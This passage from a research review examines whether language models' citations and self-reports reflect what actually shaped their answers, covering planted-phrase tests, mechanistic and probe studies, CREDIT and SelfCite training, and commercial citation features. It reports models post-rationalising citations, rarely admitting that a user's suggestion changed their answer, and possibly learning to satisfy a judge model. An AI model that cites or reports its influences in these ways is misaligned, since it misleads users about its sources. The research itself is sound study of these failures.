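| Neglected evidence | Claiming that the text gives no construction date for a building when it does |
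| Reversed reasoning | Turning "a group must be united to have influence" into "inability to unite is necessary" |
| Misread argument | Treating Napoleon as a member of the alliance that fought him |
| Broken rule | Sending someone to Canada when the text rules that out |
| Overreaching claim | Turning "almost all" into "every" |

People labelled 2,044 steps from 437 responses. Among the responses with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This rate may not be typical, because the researchers chose responses on which three automatic judges had disagreed.

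One of these responses answers a question about the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The model identifies the team as IF Brommapojkarna and adds that it is in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, which is true but appears nowhere in the context. The final answer, Stockholm Arlanda Airport, is correct, and a sentence in the context describes that airport. An attribution for the answer alone would therefore look fine, but a separate claim about Bromma would have no source to cite.

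A method that uses separate claims needs a reliable way to check them. Pham and colleagues tested how well models could identify unfaithful steps and name the type of error.

| Model | F1 for finding unfaithful steps | F1 for naming the error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

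Even the best model made a fair number of mistakes, although the test selects disputed cases, which makes it harder than everyday use. Describing the error types in the prompt raised Gemma's score for finding unfaithful steps from 68.8 to 77.5.

Pham and colleagues also used the labels to train models to reason from the context. Rewarding only correct answers raised the multi-hop F1 of Qwen3 1.7B from 17.7 to 39.1, but the share of steps that a judge model considered faithful fell from 67.7% to 63.6%. When they also rewarded faithful steps, F1 reached 40.1 and the share of faithful steps rose to 74.6%. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was one of the three models that labelled GRACE's training data, so part of the increase may come from learning to satisfy that judge. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave similar results, but a Gemma 4 model also helped label the data. Human ratings of the new responses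 would show how much of the improvement is real.

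## Do a model's own citations show what it used?

A model's own citations can help a reader find supporting text, but they are weak evidence that the model used that text. A model that cites as it writes generates each citation after the statement it belongs to. For example, it writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and then picks a document number. The answer is already fixed, so the model can post-rationalise by picking whichever document matches it.

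Wallat and colleagues suspected that post-rationalisation works through shallow matching of this kind. If so, it could also produce wrong citations. In one version of their Berlin example, a second document says only that Berlin has the best nightlife, and a model that matches words might cite that document too.

A faithful citation of the right document looks the same as a post-rationalised one, so readers can't tell them apart from the output alone. Wallat and colleagues therefore added irrelevant text to the context and checked whether the citation changed when the answer didn't. A faithful citation should stay the same.

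### Planting the answer's words in another document

They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. The questions came from Natural Questions, and the test had three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that the model cited, usually two to four tokens long, and append it to a different document.
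3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model then cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations. But the 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited, in the condition where that share was highest. The experiment didn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations were unfaithful.

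The result shows that a few matching words can be enough to make a model cite a document. It doesn't show that the answers came from memory, because the experiment left the original evidence in place. The model could have read the answer in the right document and then cited the altered one. A model that answered from memory would still pass the test if it kept citing the right document.

Wallat and colleagues point out that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, which they couldn't check. They also tested only one model on one dataset. Cohere's prompt has the model write the answer first without citations and then again with them, which may itself encourage the model to match citations to an answer it has already written.

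### A rerun with a control

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control that measures how often the model cites the same document when it contains no planted text. In one case, the model answers that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites an article about Ledger. When the researchers append "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites that summary, although the Ledger article is still there.

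For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original input and the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The whole effect is therefore due to the planted words. It was 14.0% on Natural Questions and 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, but only 2.9% on questions about web pages.

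The control matters more for passages that the model had already cited for something else. When the researchers counted any citation of the passage, the rate was 100% before planting and 79% to 90% after, so planting didn't raise it. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate after planting was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues describe using the stricter count, so this problem shouldn't affect their 55%.

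The two experiments found fairly similar rates for unrelated documents, 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen on Natural Questions, but very different rates for relevant but uncited ones, 57% and 14.0%. Part of this gap may come from scoring, because Wallat and colleagues appear to have left out answers in which the original phrase didn't reappear. If all of those answers were counted as unaffected, the 57% would still be at least 36%. The experiments also used different models and chose phrases differently, and no experiment has separated these causes.

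Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was 3 points worse on the web questions. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. This isn't surprising, since the reward didn't depend on which passage the model cited.

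They also raise an objection to their own reading of the test. The model is prompted to answer from the passages, and the altered passage does contain the claim's words once they are planted there, so the model may cite it to follow the prompt rather than to post-rationalise. They haven't checked by hand how often each explanation applies.

### What triggers a citation inside the model?

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model a short factual question with one document, which either contained the answer or stated a similar fact about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured the effect on the model's preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop.

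In their example, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the question asks for Uganda's capital. The hidden state of "Uganda" in the question depends on whether the document also mentions Uganda. Changing that hidden state alone was enough to restore or break the citation. The hidden state of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

This suggests that the model cites partly because the document and the question name the same thing, through a process that can run separately from finding the answer. However, the irrelevant documents were always about something else, so a matching name was enough to determine when to cite. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would better test whether the model relies on the name alone.

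### Do models report what changed their answers?

Zhou and colleagues tested influence directly by removing information and asking again. They told each model to end its answer with a line that names any information the answer depended on, or "none". They then compared that line with the results of removal, which allows for two kinds of error:

- an *omission*, where the information influenced the answer but the line doesn't name it;
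- a *false attribution*, where the line names information that didn't influence the answer.

They combine the two error rates into a balanced accuracy,

$$\text{BA}=1-\frac{\text{omission rate}+\text{false-attribution rate}}{2}.$$

A model that always names the information scores 0.5, and so does one that never does.

They tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions in which the user suggested an answer, sometimes a wrong one. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them rarely admitted that a suggestion had changed their answer:

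| Model | Named the suggestion when it influenced the answer | Named it when it didn't | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Models may treat a user's suggestion differently from a retrieved document. Untrained Qwen3-8B never named an influential suggestion in the main test, but it named nearly every influential passage and most of the non-influential ones. These rates for frontier models therefore don't show how often their document citations are unfaithful.

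### Training a model on its own counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues' training method, CREDIT, uses the removal test to produce labels without human annotators. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question that comes with a piece of information, and ends with a line about what it relied on.
2. The model answers the same question four times without the information, which shows whether the information was influential.
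3. The researchers rewrite only the last line to match the result. If the information was influential, the line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line says "none".
4. They fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

The training data contained information in four forms: user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. Training improved all four open models on user suggestions, although one started with fairly good scores.

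| Model | Balanced accuracy | Omission rate | False-attribution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

Part of this success is easy to achieve, because a rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree scores 0.76 to 0.89. The rule works because models seldom reach a wrong suggested answer on their own. Cases where the answer agrees with the suggestion are harder, because the rule then does no better than chance. On these cases, the three main models scored 0.69 to 0.82 after training, up from 0.49 to 0.68.

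The labels matter, because training on shuffled ones left Qwen3-8B at chance. Where the model learns to acknowledge the influence also matters. When another version trained Qwen3-8B to mention influential suggestions in its reasoning, the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74. The final line stayed at 0.50, so a user who sees only the answer would have gained nothing.

### How far does the training carry over?

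The gains carried over to some kinds of information that CREDIT hadn't used in training. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Information in the prompt | Used in training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Yes | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | Yes | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| A tag labelled as the verified answer | No | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| A user who claims expertise | No | 0.68 | 0.79 |
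| A note in the system prompt | No | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Passages arguing for a wrong answer | Similar kind, different texts | 0.66 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Two pieces that conflict | No | 0.64 | 0.75 |

With different wording, the gains shrank to 0.04 for the tag and 0.08 for the claimed expertise. Training on user suggestions alone also lowered the score for tool outputs from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

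Of these tests, the one with passages is the closest to ordinary context attribution. The main gain was that the model credited fewer of the passages that had not influenced its answer, down from 65% to between 21% and 38%. It still credited 86% to 92% of the passages that had influenced it.

When two sources conflict, such as a user's suggestion and a tool output, the model has to name the one that influenced its answer. Training raised the scores of the three main models on this task by 0.11 to 0.16. But simply crediting whichever source gives the model's answer still scored higher, at 0.84 for Qwen3-8B compared with 0.75 for the model's own statements. When another AI's answer influenced the trained Qwen models, they named it only 8% to 9% of the time.

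The method doesn't yet extend to multi-hop questions, because it requires every piece of information to point to a known answer. S2 says Varga was born in Lorn, which doesn't by itself point to "the northern coast", so the rule couldn't label it. Redundant sources would cause a different problem. The removal test misses them, so the training target would be "none" even if the answer required one of them.

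A classifier that sees only the question and the suggested answer can predict influence fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's statement raises this to 0.87, so the statement contains extra information. But a model could learn much of the task by recognising questions it tends to get wrong, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained model observes its own reasoning.

### SelfCite: rewarding citations that matter to the answer

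Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, also use removal to improve citations, but they score sets of sentences instead of labelling single pieces. Let $r$ be a statement in the answer, $C$ the context and $E$ the cited sentences. The citation is *necessary* if removing $E$ makes the statement less likely, and *sufficient* if $E$ alone keeps it likely:

$$\text{drop}=\log p(r\mid C)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E),\qquad \text{hold}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C).$$

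The reward is their sum, in which the terms for the full context cancel:

$$\text{reward}=\log p(r\mid E)-\log p(r\mid C\setminus E).$$

Scoring the whole set avoids a weakness of the ablation methods that score each source separately. In the earlier example with sources A and B, the answer has a probability of 0.9 with enough evidence and 0.1 without it. Citing only A gives a reward of $\ln(0.1/0.1)=0$ if the answer needs both sources, and $\ln(0.9/0.9)=0$ if either is enough. Citing both gives $\ln(0.9/0.1)\approx 2.2$ in both cases, so the reward favours the complete set.

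The reward doesn't penalise irrelevant sentences, though. Adding S4 to a complete citation would leave the reward about the same, so a model could earn a high reward by citing too much. Chuang and colleagues excluded most citations longer than 384 tokens and padded the rejected citations in the training data so that length alone wouldn't distinguish them from the preferred ones. Without the padding, precision on HotpotQA was 62.9 instead of 82.3.

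They applied the reward to LongCite-8B, a Llama model that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. One version generates ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest reward. Another trains the model to prefer those citations, on 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. The table shows the results on LongBench-Cite, a benchmark of long documents, where GPT-4o judges whether the cited text supports each statement.

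| Version | F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Choosing the best of ten | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Training on the winners | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |

The full method gained 5.3 points. On HotpotQA, choosing candidates by only the drop half of the reward raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, choosing by only the hold half raised it to 67.0, and using both raised it to 68.8.

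### Does the reward tie support to influence?

Because the reward measures influence and the benchmark measures support, the gain shows that citations with more influence on the model's answer also tend to support it better. In a further experiment that supports this, Chuang and colleagues trained a Llama model on citations derived from ContextCite's ablations, without human labels, and then applied their full method. The model reached an F1 of 71.5, not far below LongCite-8B.

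The link can fail if the model misreads its source. For example, citing S4 for the mistaken claim "Construction began in 1931" would earn a high reward, even though S4 contradicts the claim.

The method fails differently when the model answers from memory. Suppose the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the supplied document and 0.97 without any context. Citing the document earns a reward of $\ln(0.99/0.97)\approx 0.02$, and citing nothing earns $-0.02$. Choosing the highest reward would select the citation, although the document made almost no difference. Requiring a minimum reward for any citation would address this, but the method doesn't include that requirement.

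The reward can also miss influence that passes through the model's earlier statements, as direct attribution does, because the researchers keep those statements in place when they remove sentences from the context. They didn't report whether the final citations did better on a separate test of influence, so the published gain is only in how well the citations support the statements.

### Can a probe tell context from memory?

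For answers like "Berlin", it would help to know whether the model took the answer from the context or from memory. Attention can't show which, because an attention head may focus on the answer's place in the context even when the answer comes from memory. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a *probe*, a small classifier run on the model's hidden states, to distinguish the two.

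They built the training data from Wikipedia passages, each ending with an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with an entity's name. Only one source of the name was available each time, either the passage or the model's memory. To arrange this, they first checked whether the model could name the entity without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in so that the model had to read it.

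The main probe combines the hidden states $h_\ell$ from all layers into one vector and gives the probability $p$ that the answer came from memory:

$$p=\sigma\!\left(w\cdot\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell h_\ell+b\right).$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and training sets the layer weights $\alpha_\ell$, the vector $w$ and the constant $b$. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, this probe reached an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94 to 0.96 at the last token of the name. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passage reached about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording reveals some of the answer but not most of it. Without further training, the probe was also 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other sets of questions.

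The probe had mixed results on harder tests. When the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant, the probe traced 92% of answers to memory, so it doesn't simply detect that a passage is present. But its score fell to 0.724 when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, which is close to the situation where post-rationalised citations are most likely.

The probe can't identify which passage an answer came from. It is trained with only two labels, context and memory, and outputs a single probability, so answers taken from S1 and S4 fall into the same class. Its most natural use would be to flag answers that shouldn't have a citation. Another method would have to find the source for the rest.

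Even that use is uncertain when the context and the model's memory both contain the answer. Brink and colleagues found that the probe traced 87.1% of such answers to the context, but they had no independent labels to check this against. The removal test could show that the same passages had no influence. Both results could be right, because a model may use a fact from the context that it could also have recalled.

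Group differences in hidden states are even weaker evidence. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's hidden states on passages from its training data with those on unseen passages, and warns that an average difference between the two groups doesn't show whether a given answer came from context or memory.

### What do commercial citation features guarantee?

Anthropic's *Citations* documentation promises that the feature's results contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", but a valid pointer does not guarantee that the model used the cited text to produce its answer. The system splits the supplied documents into sentences, unless the developer provides other units, and passes them to the model with the question. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and software converts them into quoted text and positions in the document.

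This rules out invented documents and misquoted passages, which are problems when a model writes out quotations itself. But it doesn't guarantee that the cited text supports the claim or influenced the answer. For example, a pointer from "Construction began in 1931" to S4 would be valid, and so would one from "Berlin" to the document about nightlife.

Chuang and colleagues measured how well the citations from an early version of the feature, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supported its answers. Its F1 on LongBench-Cite was 81.3, slightly higher than that of their own method. On HotpotQA its precision was 94.1 and its recall 61.9, so the cited text was nearly always relevant but often left part of the answer without support.
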